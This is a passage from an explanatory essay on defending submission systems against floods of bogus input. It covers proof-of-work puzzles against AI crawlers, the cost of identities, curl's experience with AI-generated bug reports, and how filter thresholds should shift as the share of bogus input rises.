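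Client-side throttling doesn't stop attackers, because it works only on programs that the operator controls or that cooperate. But much of the damage in an overload comes from the system's own clients. Google lets a client try a request at most three times, and stops it from retrying once retries reach 10% of its traffic. The second rule cuts the worst-case growth in traffic from nearly threefold to 1.1 times. In the earlier example of a server with a capacity of 100 requests per second, the server would always recover at loads up to about 91 requests per second instead of 33, well above its normal load of 60. Google also lets only the layer directly above a failing service retry, because if three layers each made three attempts, one user's click could turn into 27 requests.

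### Charging money

Charging for each input takes into account how much a sender wants to get in, which rate limits and load shedding don't account for. A sender with one important report will accept a small charge, while one who sends ten thousand in the hope that one succeeds has to pay it ten thousand times. This works only if honest senders can afford a charge higher than what a bogus input is worth to its sender.

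Freelancer.com, a marketplace for short-term jobs, limits bids with a cap and a price. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) reports that free members may bid for six jobs a month. Fifty bids cost $4.99 and a hundred cost $8.95, or about nine cents each. The average job in the paper's data still attracted 51 bids, so the price does not deter many people who want work, but sending a million bids at that rate would cost about $90,000.

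Unlike a fee, a refundable deposit can take more from dishonest senders than from honest ones. Suppose a sender deposits $5 and loses it if the reviewer judges the submission bogus. If the reviewer wrongly rejects 2% of genuine submissions and catches 90% of bogus ones, an honest sender loses 10 cents per submission on average and a dishonest one loses $4.50. But someone still has to read every submission, and the deposit keeps out people who lack a payment card or can't spare $5, even if they would get it back.

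### Charging computation

*Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (Dwork and Naor, 1992) proposed requiring a sender's computer to evaluate a "moderately hard, but not intractable" function before an email could go through. Engineers call this *proof of work*. An honest sender would hardly notice a few seconds of computing per message, but a spammer would not have enough time to send messages in bulk.

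Most later versions use a hash function, which turns any text into a string of bits that nobody can predict without computing it. The sender takes a fixed text, such as the recipient's address and the time, and appends different numbers until the hash begins with $d$ zeros. Each attempt succeeds with probability $2^{-d}$, so the search takes $2^d$ attempts on average, while the recipient computes only one hash to check the answer. Because the text contains the address, the sender can't reuse the answer for another recipient.

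Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, calculated in two ways how hard the puzzle should be for email. They first assumed that spammers buy their own computers. Each machine cost about a dollar a day to run, and a spammer would want to earn another dollar from it. Spam prices had once been as high as 0.1 cents per message and could return to that level. At that price, a machine would bring in the two dollars by sending 2,000 messages a day. Each puzzle has to take 43 seconds to limit a machine to that number.

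They then assumed, more realistically, that spammers hijack a million computers and pay nothing for them. To keep spam down to 1% of legitimate email, the puzzle would have to take 346 seconds per message, which would limit each hijacked machine to 250 messages a day. The average computer sent about 60 legitimate messages a day, not counting mailing lists, and those would need almost six hours of computing.

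Laurie and Clayton compared these limits with a day of outgoing mail from about 50,000 customers of a large British internet provider.

| | Spammers buy machines | Spammers hijack machines |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle time per message | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Limit as a multiple of average honest use | 8 | 4 |
| Honest senders over the daily limit | 0.62% | 1.56% |
| Honest senders over the hourly limit | 5% | 13% |

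The multiple of 8 allows for spammers having machines up to four times faster. The hourly figures are higher because many people turn on their computer, send all their mail and turn it off again. Laurie and Clayton concluded that no single puzzle for every email could stop spammers while sparing ordinary senders, and that a workable scheme would need a gap of many orders of magnitude between the two groups.

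Several of their inputs were guesses, especially the price of spam and the number of hijacked machines. But the argument depends on the ratio between what attackers and honest senders can compute, so it doesn't go out of date as computers get faster. It seems to have persuaded at least one of the scheme's inventors, Dwork, who agreed in a conversation reported by CircleID that hijacked machines made the scheme unusable. The same article describes a repair by Camp and Liu, who combine the puzzles with a reputation system. By their figure, a computer that has only just started sending email is at least 95% likely to be sending spam, so there is a case for requiring more work from strangers than from established senders. But the recipient then has to be able to identify senders.

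### Puzzles against AI crawlers

Puzzles have come back since 2025 as a defence against crawlers, programs that copy web pages in bulk, often to supply AI companies with text. Crawlers disrupted the public library catalogue at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill on several consecutive days, according to Casden, Romani and colleagues (2025). Traffic to a hobby site with video game statistics rose from 50,000 to over 4 million requests a day, according to *Anubis* (Ramblings of a Tampa engineer, 2026). Thousands of those requests opened a connection and immediately closed it, and they continued after the server started returning errors.

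Anubis, the program in that post's title, makes a visitor's browser solve a hash puzzle before the site sends the page. At the default difficulty setting of 4, the hash must start with four zeros in base 16, or 16 zero bits, which takes about 65,000 attempts. The browser then has access for a week.

This is far too little work to deter bots. Ormandy, in *Anubis* (2025), measured about two million attempts per second on a small virtual machine of the kind Google offers for free. He used the project's 11,508 GitHub stars as a rough count of the sites that use it. That one machine could earn a week's access to all of them in six minutes. Raising the setting by one makes the puzzle 16 times harder, but even at 6 the machine would need only about 26 hours, which would still cost almost nothing. Meanwhile, visitors have to solve the puzzle in a browser, perhaps on an old phone.

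Ryabitsev-Prime, the administrator of kernel.org, which hosts the Linux source code, reported that bots were solving puzzles at setting 5, and that at 6 only extremely patient people could use the site. One user replied that his laptop had once taken over three minutes to solve a puzzle. Laurie and Clayton's objection applies here too, with a wider gap in the attacker's favour.

Some sites have still found Anubis useful. Duke University Libraries began introducing it in June 2025 and report that it blocks bots while letting people with common browsers through. They attribute this to bots tending not to run JavaScript, the language the puzzle is written in. If they are right, Anubis works by testing whether a visitor's software runs JavaScript, and the puzzle's difficulty hardly matters. That test works until bot developers decide that running JavaScript is worthwhile. In August 2025 the code-hosting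 site Codeberg complained that AI crawlers could now solve the puzzles, in a statement that Pro reposted in *Codeberg*.

All of these are operators' own accounts, with no unprotected site for comparison, so they show that puzzles can help for a while but not by how much. They also leave out visitors who gave up. Knowledgespeak reports that over 90% of the 66 respondents to an April 2025 survey by the Confederation of Open Access Repositories, whose members publish research free of charge, regularly encountered AI bots. Some repositories had restricted access by machines and accidentally shut out the scholarly indexes and directories that bring them readers.

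### When writing was the price

The effort of writing used to limit how much people submitted, without anyone having to set a limit. On 19 April 2023, Freelancer.com removed that effort for some cover letters by giving members on its larger plans a button that writes a letter for a particular job. Cui and colleagues compared workers who had the button with workers who didn't, and measured how well a letter fitted a job by how much their distinctive words overlapped.

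Access to the tool raised the fit of workers' letters by 0.16 standard deviations, and using it raised the fit by 1.31. Workers who had previously written generic letters gained the most, so the letters became more alike. Employers reacted within a month. According to the study's latest version, the link between fit and callbacks fell by 52%, and the link between a worker's reputation score and callbacks grew by 22%.

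The link also weakened by 36% for letters written without the tool, compared with 70% for those written with it. Employers couldn't see which letters came from the tool, so applicants who wrote their own lost part of the reward for doing so. Newcomers probably lose the most from the shift towards reputation, since they have none yet.

The evidence that letters lost their value is stronger than the evidence that the tool helped anyone. Narayanan's collection cites an older version of the study, in which AI raised callbacks by 51%. In the latest version, the gain from access is 5.2%, and Cui and colleagues call even this only suggestive. The cause of the 52% fall is also somewhat uncertain. That figure compares the whole market before and after the launch, and OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month earlier, so some of the "unassisted" letters may have been written with GPT-4. This makes little difference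 to an employer, who receives letters that took little effort to write either way. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages over the few months they observed.

The monthly caps limited how many letters each worker could send, so the study mainly measures the loss of a signal rather than growth in volume.

### What a cap is worth depends on the price of an identity

A cap per person works only if the system can tell people apart. In a *Sybil attack*, one party poses as many to defeat per-person caps or votes. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), proved that without a central authority to vouch for identities, a system can rule out such attacks only under the "extreme and unrealistic" assumptions that all participants have nearly equal resources and act in coordination.

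Suppose a system with no authority makes each newcomer solve a puzzle. The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest computer. An attacker with 50 times that computing power can pass the test 50 times, so the test works only if everyone has about the same resources. The system also has to test everyone at the same moment, because otherwise an attacker can use the same machine to pass as one person today and another tomorrow.

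Most websites have a central authority, their operator, but this only helps if the operator can tell people apart. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gave no method for making sure each person gets only one identity. In practice, somebody has to check by hand or in person, which is expensive and slow, and cancel lost and stolen identities.

For an operator who can't rule out Sybil attacks, the useful quantity is their cost. If each identity costs $p$ dollars and allows $m$ submissions a month, then sending $N$ submissions in a month costs

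$$\text{cost} = p \cdot \frac{N}{m} .$$

If each identity costs $5 and can submit twice a month, sending 1,000 submissions in a month takes 500 identities and costs $2,500. If an identity is an email address that costs a cent, the same 1,000 submissions cost $5 and the cap is almost worthless. In either case, a reviewer who needs 9.6 minutes per report would spend 160 hours on them.

The $2,500 is also a one-off expense. If nobody cancels the identities, they allow 12,000 submissions over a year, at about 21 cents each. If the operator instead catches each bogus submission with probability $q$ and cancels the identity behind it, an identity lasts for $1/q$ submissions on average. Each submission then costs the attacker $pq$, where $p$ is the price of an identity. That is $2.50 if the operator catches half of them and 50 cents if it catches a tenth. Raising the price of an identity and improving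 the filter therefore multiply each other's effect.

Whether $2.50 is enough depends on what the attacker gains. It would stop an advertiser who earns a fraction of a cent per message, but not someone whose bug reports each have a one-in-a-hundred chance of a $500 reward, since that chance is worth $5.

### Ways to make identities expensive

The oldest check in common use is the CAPTCHA, a task meant to be easy for people and hard for software. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) describes such tasks as difficult for "contemporary programs", but programs have improved, and models that interpret images can now solve many of the picture puzzles. Paid workers will solve the rest for a fraction of a cent each. *NGCaptcha* (2025) makes the visitor's computer finish a hash puzzle before showing the pictures. This adds a little computing to every attempt, but an attacker with fast hardware has the same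 advantage here as against Anubis. A CAPTCHA also doesn't identify anyone, so the same person can pass it many times.

In a document check, the user submits a passport or driving licence, often with a photograph of their face. In *device attestation*, a chip in a phone or computer signs a statement that the request comes from a genuine device. An attacker can create any number of false accounts but has trouble getting real people to connect to them, so social-graph methods look for large groups of accounts with few links to everybody else and limit how many of those accounts they accept.

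An issuer of *personhood credentials*, such as a government office, checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't yet have a credential, and then issues one. The holder can later prove to a website that they have a credential without revealing which one. The website sees a pseudonym that stays the same on each visit, so it can enforce a cap, but it can't match that pseudonym with the one another website sees.

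The entries below follow from how each method works and not from a common test.

| Method | What an attacker needs for another identity | What honest users give up | Who has trouble getting in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA | Software or a fraction of a cent | A few seconds, and some data if the site tracks behaviour | People with impaired sight or hearing |
| Document check | A forged, stolen or borrowed document | Name, date of birth and often a face | People without papers or with reason to stay anonymous |
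| Device attestation | Another device | Freedom to modify the device | Owners of old or unusual devices |
| Social graph | Real people who will connect to a false account | A record of whom they know | Newcomers and people with few contacts |
| Personhood credential | Another person's credential | Little, if the issuer and the cryptography are sound | People whom no issuer has enrolled |

In theory, personhood credentials offer the best combination of strength and privacy, but they are the least tested at scale. A dishonest or careless issuer can create credentials for any number of fake people. Holders can also lend or sell their credentials. If enough people would do so for $5, the attacker in the example above still pays $2,500.

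None of these methods tests whether a submission is any good. Sincere people who send AI-written reports of bugs that don't exist would pass them all. A check can also do harm where honest users have the most to fear from being identified, as on a whistle-blower tip line.

An operator can reduce the exclusion by making the check optional. Each person who passes gets their own token bucket, and everyone else shares a single small bucket. Someone without identity documents can still submit a report, and an attacker with ten thousand free email addresses can draw only on the shared bucket. During a flood, however, genuine reports from people who haven't passed the check compete with bogus ones for the same few tokens.

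## How curl, Google and arXiv changed their intake

curl, a software project for transferring data over the internet, has tried a series of intake controls since 2025. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has published figures at almost every step. He estimates that curl has thirty billion installations, including in phones, cars and televisions, so a security flaw in it could affect almost everyone. A team of seven checks reports of such flaws, and in 2025 Stenberg was the only one of them who worked on curl full time.

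### Junk reports and a cash reward

In April 2019 curl began paying for reports of vulnerabilities, which are bugs an attacker could exploit. People submitted them through HackerOne, a website that handles such reports for many organisations. Six years later Stenberg counted 520 reports. The team had confirmed 78 (15%) as vulnerabilities, and another 104 described ordinary bugs. Only 11 were labelled "AI slop", the project's term for machine-written junk. The other 327 were useless for other reasons, so reports labelled as AI slop were a small share of the bad ones. The programme had paid out $86,000 by then, according to Open Source Security's *curl vs ai with daniel stenberg* (2025), or about $1,100 per vulnerability and $165 per report of any kind.

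In May 2025 Stenberg threatened to ban anyone who sent AI slop, but the junk reports kept coming, as It's FOSS's *cURL Gets Rid of Its Bug Bounty Program Over AI Slop Overrun* (2026) recounts. Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), from that July, explains why bans hardly worked. HackerOne lowers a user's reputation when a project rejects their report, and the project can ban them, but they can open a new account the next week.

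In the first half of 2025, curl received about two reports a week. About 20% were AI slop, and only about 5% had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. Three or four people each spent half an hour to three hours on every report, for a total of 1.5 to 12 hours. At that rate, the team had to review about twenty reports to find one vulnerability, which took 30 to 240 hours. Some members had perhaps three hours a week for curl, and in one week in July the team received eight reports.

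Stenberg considered charging a fee for each report and refunding it if the report was good. He thought this hostile for a project that wants to be open to everyone, and neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to collect the money. In August 2025 he proposed on the curl mailing list that the project first move from HackerOne to GitHub, then stop paying for reports if that didn't help enough, and finally require something like a deposit or a contract. He suspected that ending the payments wouldn't change much, because many of the people who sent junk seemed to believe they were helping.

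By the end of 2025, AI tools were also producing some of the best reports. *Daniel's week* of 13 December, one of Stenberg's regular emails, lists six reports, of which two were clearly slop and one described a real problem. Researchers had used AI tools to find all three vulnerabilities that curl was then waiting to announce, so a ban on AI would have kept out those reports as well as the slop.

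The rate then jumped to about nine reports a week. curl had received twenty since New Year, according to *Daniel's week* of 16 January 2026. Seven of them arrived within sixteen hours, and none of those seven identified a vulnerability, although some described real bugs. Ten days after that post, Stenberg announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that payments would stop on 31 January.

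### The reports come back, and most are right

curl moved its reports to GitHub at the same time. In *curl security moves again* (2026), written in late February, Stenberg reported that the inflow had "dried out substantially". He also called the move a mistake. GitHub sent the full text of confidential reports out by email, gave the team no way to publish the invalid ones, and had no labels for marking slop. On 1 March curl returned to HackerOne, still without payment.

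The number of reports also rose again. By mid-April one arrived every 20 hours on average, according to *Daniel's week* of 18 April 2026. That is 8.4 a week, about double the 2025 average. But Stenberg no longer considered slop a problem. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) he put the share of reports that were confirmed at 15–16%, at or slightly above its 2024 level. Almost every report showed signs of AI use, including detailed duplicates that people would not have produced by hand.

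Multiplying the number of reports by the share confirmed gives the number of vulnerabilities the team had to deal with:

| Period | Reports per week | Share confirmed | Vulnerabilities per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six years to spring 2025 | 1.7 | 15% | 0.25 |
| First half of 2025 | about 2 | about 5% | 0.1 |
| April 2026 | 8.4 | 15–16% | 1.3 |

The number of vulnerabilities per week rose about thirteenfold in a year. The early 2025 figure is based on only a handful of confirmed reports, so the exact multiple is unreliable, but the number clearly rose.

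A genuine report also takes more work than a bogus one, which the team can close once it has checked the claim. For a genuine report, as Stenberg describes in *curl up 2026 summary*, someone has to judge how serious the flaw is, write a fix, find which version introduced it, write a public advisory and correspond with the finder. In late May curl had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, already a record. *Daniel's week* counted thirteen on 5 June 2026 and eighteen on 12 June. Stenberg apologised to other contributors because he had no time to review their code, and his wife worried about his working hours for the first time.

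If curl had had a perfect filter, only reports of real problems would have reached the team. Stenberg says in a later post, *curl on OSS-Scanner*, that about 43% of the year's reports described ordinary bugs. Together with the vulnerabilities, about 58% of reports described real problems. At that rate, the filter would have let through 4.9 of April's 8.4 weekly reports, more than twice as many as curl received in total in early 2025. It would have spared the team the easiest part of the work. In the queue described earlier, the genuine inputs alone can then exceed capacity. When they do, the operator has to add people, do less work per report or leave some reports waiting.

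Stenberg asked on social media whether other projects saw the same trend, and maintainers of more than twenty, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said they did. He called the poll unscientific, since people who were seeing a flood were the most likely to answer.

### A month without reports

In June Stenberg announced that curl would take a break from vulnerability reports. According to *curl summer of bliss* (2026), the HackerOne form would close at midnight on 1 July and reopen at 9:00 on 3 August, and the team would ignore reports sent by email. Ordinary bug reports and code contributions could continue on GitHub. Customers with a paid support contract would get full service throughout, but anyone else with an emergency would have to wait until August.

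Only one report came in during the closure, to Stenberg's private address, and he ignored it. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), he wrote that the closure was possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers felt relieved within days and went back to work they had put off. No company bought a support contract to get around the closure. Stenberg concluded from this that commercial users weren't worried, but some may not have noticed the closure.

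The closure should have held back over thirty reports, at the usual late-spring rate of more than one a day. *Daniel's week* of 8 August 2026 counts only seven in the first week after the form reopened, one of them a confirmed vulnerability of low severity. In his weekly mails for August 2026, Stenberg described the rate as still rather low the following week, though one researcher sent AI slop and was banned. Nobody recorded what happened to the missing reports. The people who would have sent them may have turned to other software. A general lull is less likely, because Stenberg also belongs to security teams that kept accepting reports in July, and the flood there hardly slowed.

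Closing the form for a month gave curl's maintainers a brief rest, but the flaws were still in the code. By early October, curl had twenty-two vulnerabilities waiting, as Stenberg wrote in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026). *curl 8.23.0*, his post on the release that followed, reports twenty-four fixes.

One of those flaws also shows the risk of closing the form. On 15 September a researcher at the AI company Anthropic reported a bug that could, under unusual conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The team confirmed it within hours and brought the release forward by two weeks. If the researcher had found it on 1 July, the form would have been shut for another 33 days. curl rated the flaw HIGH, the second most serious of its four levels, and had published only two others at that level since 2021. Flaws that serious are rare enough that a one-month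 closure seems a reasonable risk for an exhausted team, but a much longer one would be harder to defend.

### Public reports and a higher bar

From 26 October 2026, curl asked people to report vulnerabilities rated LOW or MEDIUM on its public GitHub issue tracker, and to keep only HIGH and CRITICAL reports private on HackerOne. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* says only that reporters may report the less serious flaws publicly. It also asks them to explain the problem briefly in their own words instead of pasting long AI-written text.

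Stenberg doesn't expect the change to reduce the work per report, but outsiders can now share it. They can dispute a rating, suggest a fix or look for related flaws before the release. Attackers can also read the reports, which gives them somewhat longer to exploit a flaw before users have the fix. He accepts this for minor flaws because he sees no way to avoid it. Over 90% of recent reports were quickly recognisable as less serious than HIGH, so most of the work moves into public view. The reporter makes the first guess at severity, and Stenberg says that reporters almost never underestimate a problem, so they are much more likely to keep a minor flaw private by mistake than to publish a serious one.

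The project also raised its bar for the LOW rating. Many recent reports described combinations of settings that nobody was likely to use, and curl now treats more of these as ordinary bugs. It could not ignore all LOW vulnerabilities, because if curl refuses to assign a CVE number (a public identifier for a software vulnerability) to a real one, the finder can appeal and have someone else assign it.

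A large batch soon tested the new rules. At the end of October a curl maintainer signed the project up for OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic service that uses AI to search open-source code for vulnerabilities. On 5 November it sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg entered them in the public tracker over several days so that his colleagues wouldn't have to face them all at once, in effect applying a rate limit by hand. The team reached these verdicts:

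| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all rated LOW | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The wrong one had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

In this batch, 91% of the findings were real problems, a far better rate than for the human-sent reports of the bounty years, but only 11% were vulnerabilities. Earlier AI scans had also labeled too many findings as vulnerabilities. In May, Anthropic's Mythos model reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and the team agreed with one. The 11% is not quite comparable with the 15–16% from April, because the team had adopted a stricter standard in between. Eleven of the bugs were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote about the batch. He said that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial.

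### Why the junk stopped

Junk reports fell soon after the payments ended, but it is unclear how much ending the payments contributed. curl changed platform in the same week, and AI models improved over the same months. In February, Stenberg wondered whether the move to GitHub had caused part of the drop, or whether the senders of junk hadn't found the new address yet.

Curl accepted reports through HackerOne again from March, and the volume soon exceeded its former level. Junk reports remained rare, so the platform can't be the reason. The remaining explanations are the end of payments and better tools. Someone who in 2025 would have sent an invented bug, believing it was real, might have sent a real one in April 2026 because their software had improved. The end of payments fits a drop within a few weeks better than gradual improvement in models does. Better tools fit the lasting change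 in quality, especially since other projects saw it too. Stenberg's list of those projects doesn't separate those that paid for reports from those that never did, which would be the most useful comparison.

The second flood came without any payment from curl, so it didn't depend on curl's money. Stenberg was right to doubt that ending the payments would reduce the load for long.

These figures also come from one project, and the people burdened by the reports decided which ones counted as junk. But curl publishes both the valid and invalid reports, so outsiders can check those decisions.

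### Pauses, splits and caps elsewhere

Google paused its intake of open-source vulnerability reports from 1 October 2026, and GitHub split its vulnerability programme. A pause turns away good and bad reports alike, as curl's did in July. A split lets an organisation treat reports differently, as curl does by severity, but somebody has to sort them. curl can leave the first sorting to reporters because their mistakes are mostly on the safe side, but a programme that pays more for serious flaws gives reporters a reason to exaggerate severity.

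Platforms that change their rules sometimes explain that report volume has risen while the valid share has held steady, which means that valid reports have risen by the same factor. The share of curl's reports confirmed as real vulnerabilities was about the same in April 2026 as in 2024. By late May, curl was receiving four to five times as many reports as in 2024, so at a steady share it was also receiving four to five times as many real vulnerabilities. Rejecting four fifths of the reports at random would have brought the workload back to normal but also discarded four fifths of the vulnerabilities.

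Small projects have trouble measuring such shares because they get few reports. At 8.4 reports a week, curl gets about 36 a month, and if 15% of them are valid, the monthly share has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. A study in the management journal *Organization Science* covers 6,957 submissions, enough to bring the standard error of any share below 1 point. But a larger sample does not separate the effects of two causes that changed at the same time.

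In October 2026 arXiv, an online archive where researchers post papers, often before peer review, introduced a cap on submissions. A cap per person reduces the total more when a few people send many of the papers. Suppose an archive receives 1,000 papers a month, 500 from ten people who send 50 each and 500 from people who send one each. A cap of five per person cuts the total to 550. If 1,000 people send one paper each, the cap changes nothing. In 2025 curl was closer to the second case. Stenberg wrote that even if one bad reporter went away, there were a thousand more.

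## Separate bogus inputs from genuine ones

curl's maintainers could limit when and where people reported flaws, but they still had to read each report to find out whether it was real. A *filter* is a program that makes a first guess at this. It gives each input a score for how likely it is to be bogus and rejects those above a threshold. A threshold that works well on ordinary days can fail in a flood, even if the filter is as accurate as before.

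### The same filter on a quiet day and in a flood

Suppose a service receives 99,000 genuine and 1,000 bogus inputs a day. Its filter catches 95% of the bogus inputs and wrongly rejects 2% of the genuine ones (its *false-positive rate*). Then someone sends 891,000 bogus inputs in a day.

| | Quiet day | Flood |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine inputs | 99,000 | 99,000 |
| Bogus inputs | 1,000 | 891,000 |
| Genuine inputs rejected | 1,980 | 1,980 |
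| Bogus inputs rejected | 950 | 846,450 |
| Bogus inputs accepted | 50 | 44,550 |
| Share of rejections that are right | 32% | 99.8% |
| Bogus share of accepted inputs | 0.05% | 31% |

On the quiet day, only about a third of the rejections are right, although both error rates look small. This is because the *base rate*, the share of all inputs that are bogus before filtering, is only 1%. Genuine inputs are so numerous that the 2% rejected by mistake outnumber the 95% of bogus inputs rejected correctly. In the flood, the base rate is 90%. An operator who checked only the rejections would think the filter had improved, even though almost a third of the inputs it accepts are now bogus.

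The operator can estimate the base rate from the share of inputs that the filter rejects. If the base rate is $f$, the rejected share is $r = 0.95f + 0.02(1-f)$, so

$$f = \frac{r - 0.02}{0.93} .$$

The filter rejects 2.93% of inputs on the quiet day and 85.7% in the flood, which gives an estimated share of bogus inputs of 1% on the quiet day and 90% in the flood. The estimate will be too low if the attacker has found bogus inputs that the filter catches less often.

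### Setting the threshold from the costs

Let $c_R$ be the cost of rejecting a genuine input and $c_A$ the cost of accepting a bogus one. If an input is bogus with probability $p$, rejecting it costs $(1-p)\,c_R$ on average and accepting it costs $p\,c_A$. Rejection is cheaper when

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{c_R}{c_A} .$$

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, use a version of this rule for email that also gives credit for correct decisions. If losing a genuine email is ten times as bad as letting a spam message through, their filter rejects a message only when it is at least 5.5 times as likely to be spam as genuine. If losing a genuine email is a thousand times as bad, the threshold rises to about 500 times as likely.

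The probability $p$ depends on the input and on the base rate. Suppose inputs that look like this one make up a share of bogus inputs $L$ times as large as their share of genuine ones. This number is the *likelihood ratio*. With $b$ bogus and $g$ genuine inputs a day, Bayes' rule gives $p/(1-p) = L \cdot b/g$, so the filter should reject when

$$L > \frac{c_R}{c_A} \cdot \frac{g}{b} .$$

If rejecting a genuine input costs \$2 and accepting a bogus one costs \$1, the threshold is $2 \times 99 = 198$ on the quiet day and $2/9$, or about 0.22, in the flood. The threshold falls by a factor of 891, the same factor by which the bogus inputs increased. In the flood it is below 1, so the filter should reject some inputs that look more like genuine ones than bogus ones.

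The next table compares the original setting with a more lenient and a stricter one, with invented but plausible error rates.

| Setting | Bogus caught | Genuine rejected | Cost on a quiet day | Cost in the flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 0% | $1,000 | $891,000 |
| Lenient | 70% | 0.1% | $498 | $267,498 |
| Original | 95% | 2% | $4,010 | $48,510 |
| Strict | 99% | 10% | $19,810 | $28,710 |

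On a quiet day, the original setting costs four times as much as having no filter. In the flood it saves a lot of money, but the strict setting saves more. An operator can prepare several settings and switch as the estimated base rate rises. However, an attacker could send easily recognised junk just to trigger the strict setting, which rejects 9,900 genuine inputs a day.

These calculations also assume that every bogus input is equally harmful, but in the traffic-camera tests described earlier, the few attacked images that a filter missed caused almost all the damage.

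### Review capacity

A false positive does less harm if a person checks the flagged inputs before the system discards them. Suppose reviewers can check 3,000 inputs a day. On the quiet day they can read all 2,930 flagged inputs and restore the 1,980 genuine ones, which are only delayed. In the flood the filter flags 848,430 inputs, and a random 3,000 of them would include about seven genuine ones. The reviewers would do more good by reading the inputs closest to the threshold, or by reading 3,000 of the accepted inputs, about 940 of which would be bogus.

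Many operators therefore set the threshold so that the filter flags only as many inputs as people can read. *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (Drew, Brautbar and colleagues, 2026) describes such a filter at the security company CrowdStrike. It looks for people who misuse the company's product, for example by logging in through a stolen customer account and switching off the product's alarms.

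The filter first finds unusual events with an *isolation forest*, which repeatedly splits the records at random. Unusual records end up alone after fewer splits. The filter then adds points for signs that investigators have ranked from "somewhat good" to "extremely bad", and sends the highest-scoring events to the investigators. Because investigators can review only a limited number of events, they miss some abuse. In past data, the most unusual 20% of events included every known case of abuse, and the most unusual 2.5% included about 40% of them.

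CrowdStrike ran the model on live data for five months alongside its older, hand-written rules. Investigators reviewed 173 of the model's alerts and found 23 real cases (13%), compared with 71 in the 1,925 alerts they reviewed from the rules (3.7%). Of the model's 23 cases, 19 were not in the rules' high-priority queue. Investigators still found three times as many cases through the rules, because they read eleven times as many of those alerts. The trial is therefore better evidence for adding the model than for switching off the rules.

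The model found 39% of 28 past cases, and the rules found 4%. Drew and colleagues report this as a 35% increase in coverage, but the increase is 35 percentage points, or roughly tenfold. They tuned the model on the same data, so the live trial is more convincing. Neither test can include abuse that nobody noticed.

### Signals and what they cost to fake

A filter can use an input's content and timing, the history of the account that sent it, and links between accounts. Each signal has its own likelihood ratio, and the simplest way to combine the signals is to multiply their ratios, a method called *naive Bayes*.

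Suppose a bug report resembles earlier junk (a ratio of 10), comes from a day-old account (5) and arrives in a burst (4). The product is 200, just above the quiet-day threshold of 198. If the sender rewrites the text so it no longer resembles junk, the product falls to 20 and the report gets through.

Naive Bayes multiplies the probabilities of the signals, which assumes that the signals are independent within each group, genuine and bogus. This assumption is often false. When a television programme sends thousands of viewers to a website, they arrive in a burst and most of them have new accounts, so naive Bayes counts one event as two independent pieces of evidence.

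Content is the easiest signal to fake, since a language model can reword a message with little effort. Timing is also easy to fake, because a program can wait a random number of minutes between messages. However, these delays slow the flood, which is part of what the operator wants.

People can buy an account history instead of taking the time to build one. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, a researcher named Litman found Facebook posts in which people traded worker IDs for Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks.

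Links between accounts are usually the most expensive signal for an attacker to hide. Accounts that share a phone, a payment card or a network address probably belong together, so an attacker who wants a thousand accounts to look unrelated needs a thousand of each. Family members and library users share these things too, so links alone are weak evidence that an account is bogus.

CrowdStrike's filter also compares each user's browser and device with those the user has used before. Someone who has always used Chrome gets an unusual score the first time they use Firefox. To avoid such a score, a thief with a stolen password would have to find out which browser and device the victim normally uses and copy them.

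*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 studies of attacks on models that use tabular data, such as loan applications. It distinguishes features that an attacker can alter freely from those that are fixed or too costly to alter, such as a date of birth. Some fields also constrain each other, such as a total debt that must equal the sum of its parts. A filter is harder to evade when it relies mostly on features that would cost an attacker more to fake than a successful input would bring in.

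### The game between filter and spammer

An *adaptive attacker* changes the inputs after seeing how the defence responds. A 2018 paper, also titled *Adversarial classification*, gives the example of a fraudster who may switch to smaller, more frequent payments after learning that large ones attract attention.

Dalvi and colleagues modelled this as a game in which the spammer loses something with each change to a message and gains a fixed reward if the message gets through. The spammer looks for the set of changes that brings the score below the threshold with the smallest total loss, and makes them only if that loss is less than the reward.

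In the experiments, the spammer's reward was 20, minus 1 for each added word. Suppose a message's score is 6 points above the threshold, on a logarithmic scale where the signals add up. If each innocent word lowers the score by 0.5, the spammer needs 12 words and adds them. If each lowers it by only 0.2, the spammer needs 30 and gives up.

The filter can use the same reasoning to work out which spam messages a spammer would have disguised as the message it received. It then counts their combined probability as evidence that the message is spam. A message with just enough innocent words to pass becomes suspicious, because a spammer who makes as few changes as possible stops just past the threshold.

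Dalvi and colleagues tested this on a linguistics mailing list with 481 spam and 2,412 genuine messages. They penalised losing a genuine message ten times as heavily as missing a spam message.

| Filter | Spammer's changes | Spam missed | Genuine messages rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary | Added words | 481 | 2 |
| Adversary-aware | Added words | 93 | 0 |
| Ordinary | Synonyms | 408 | 2 |
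| Adversary-aware | Synonyms | 164 | 1 |

Twenty added words were enough to get every spam message past the ordinary filter. The adversary-aware filter recovered all of that loss, and much of the loss caused by swapping in synonyms. But it was given the spammer's exact costs and rewards, and the spammer assumed it faced an ordinary filter. A real spammer who added a few more words than necessary might get past the adversary-aware one.

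### Filters that added content cannot fool

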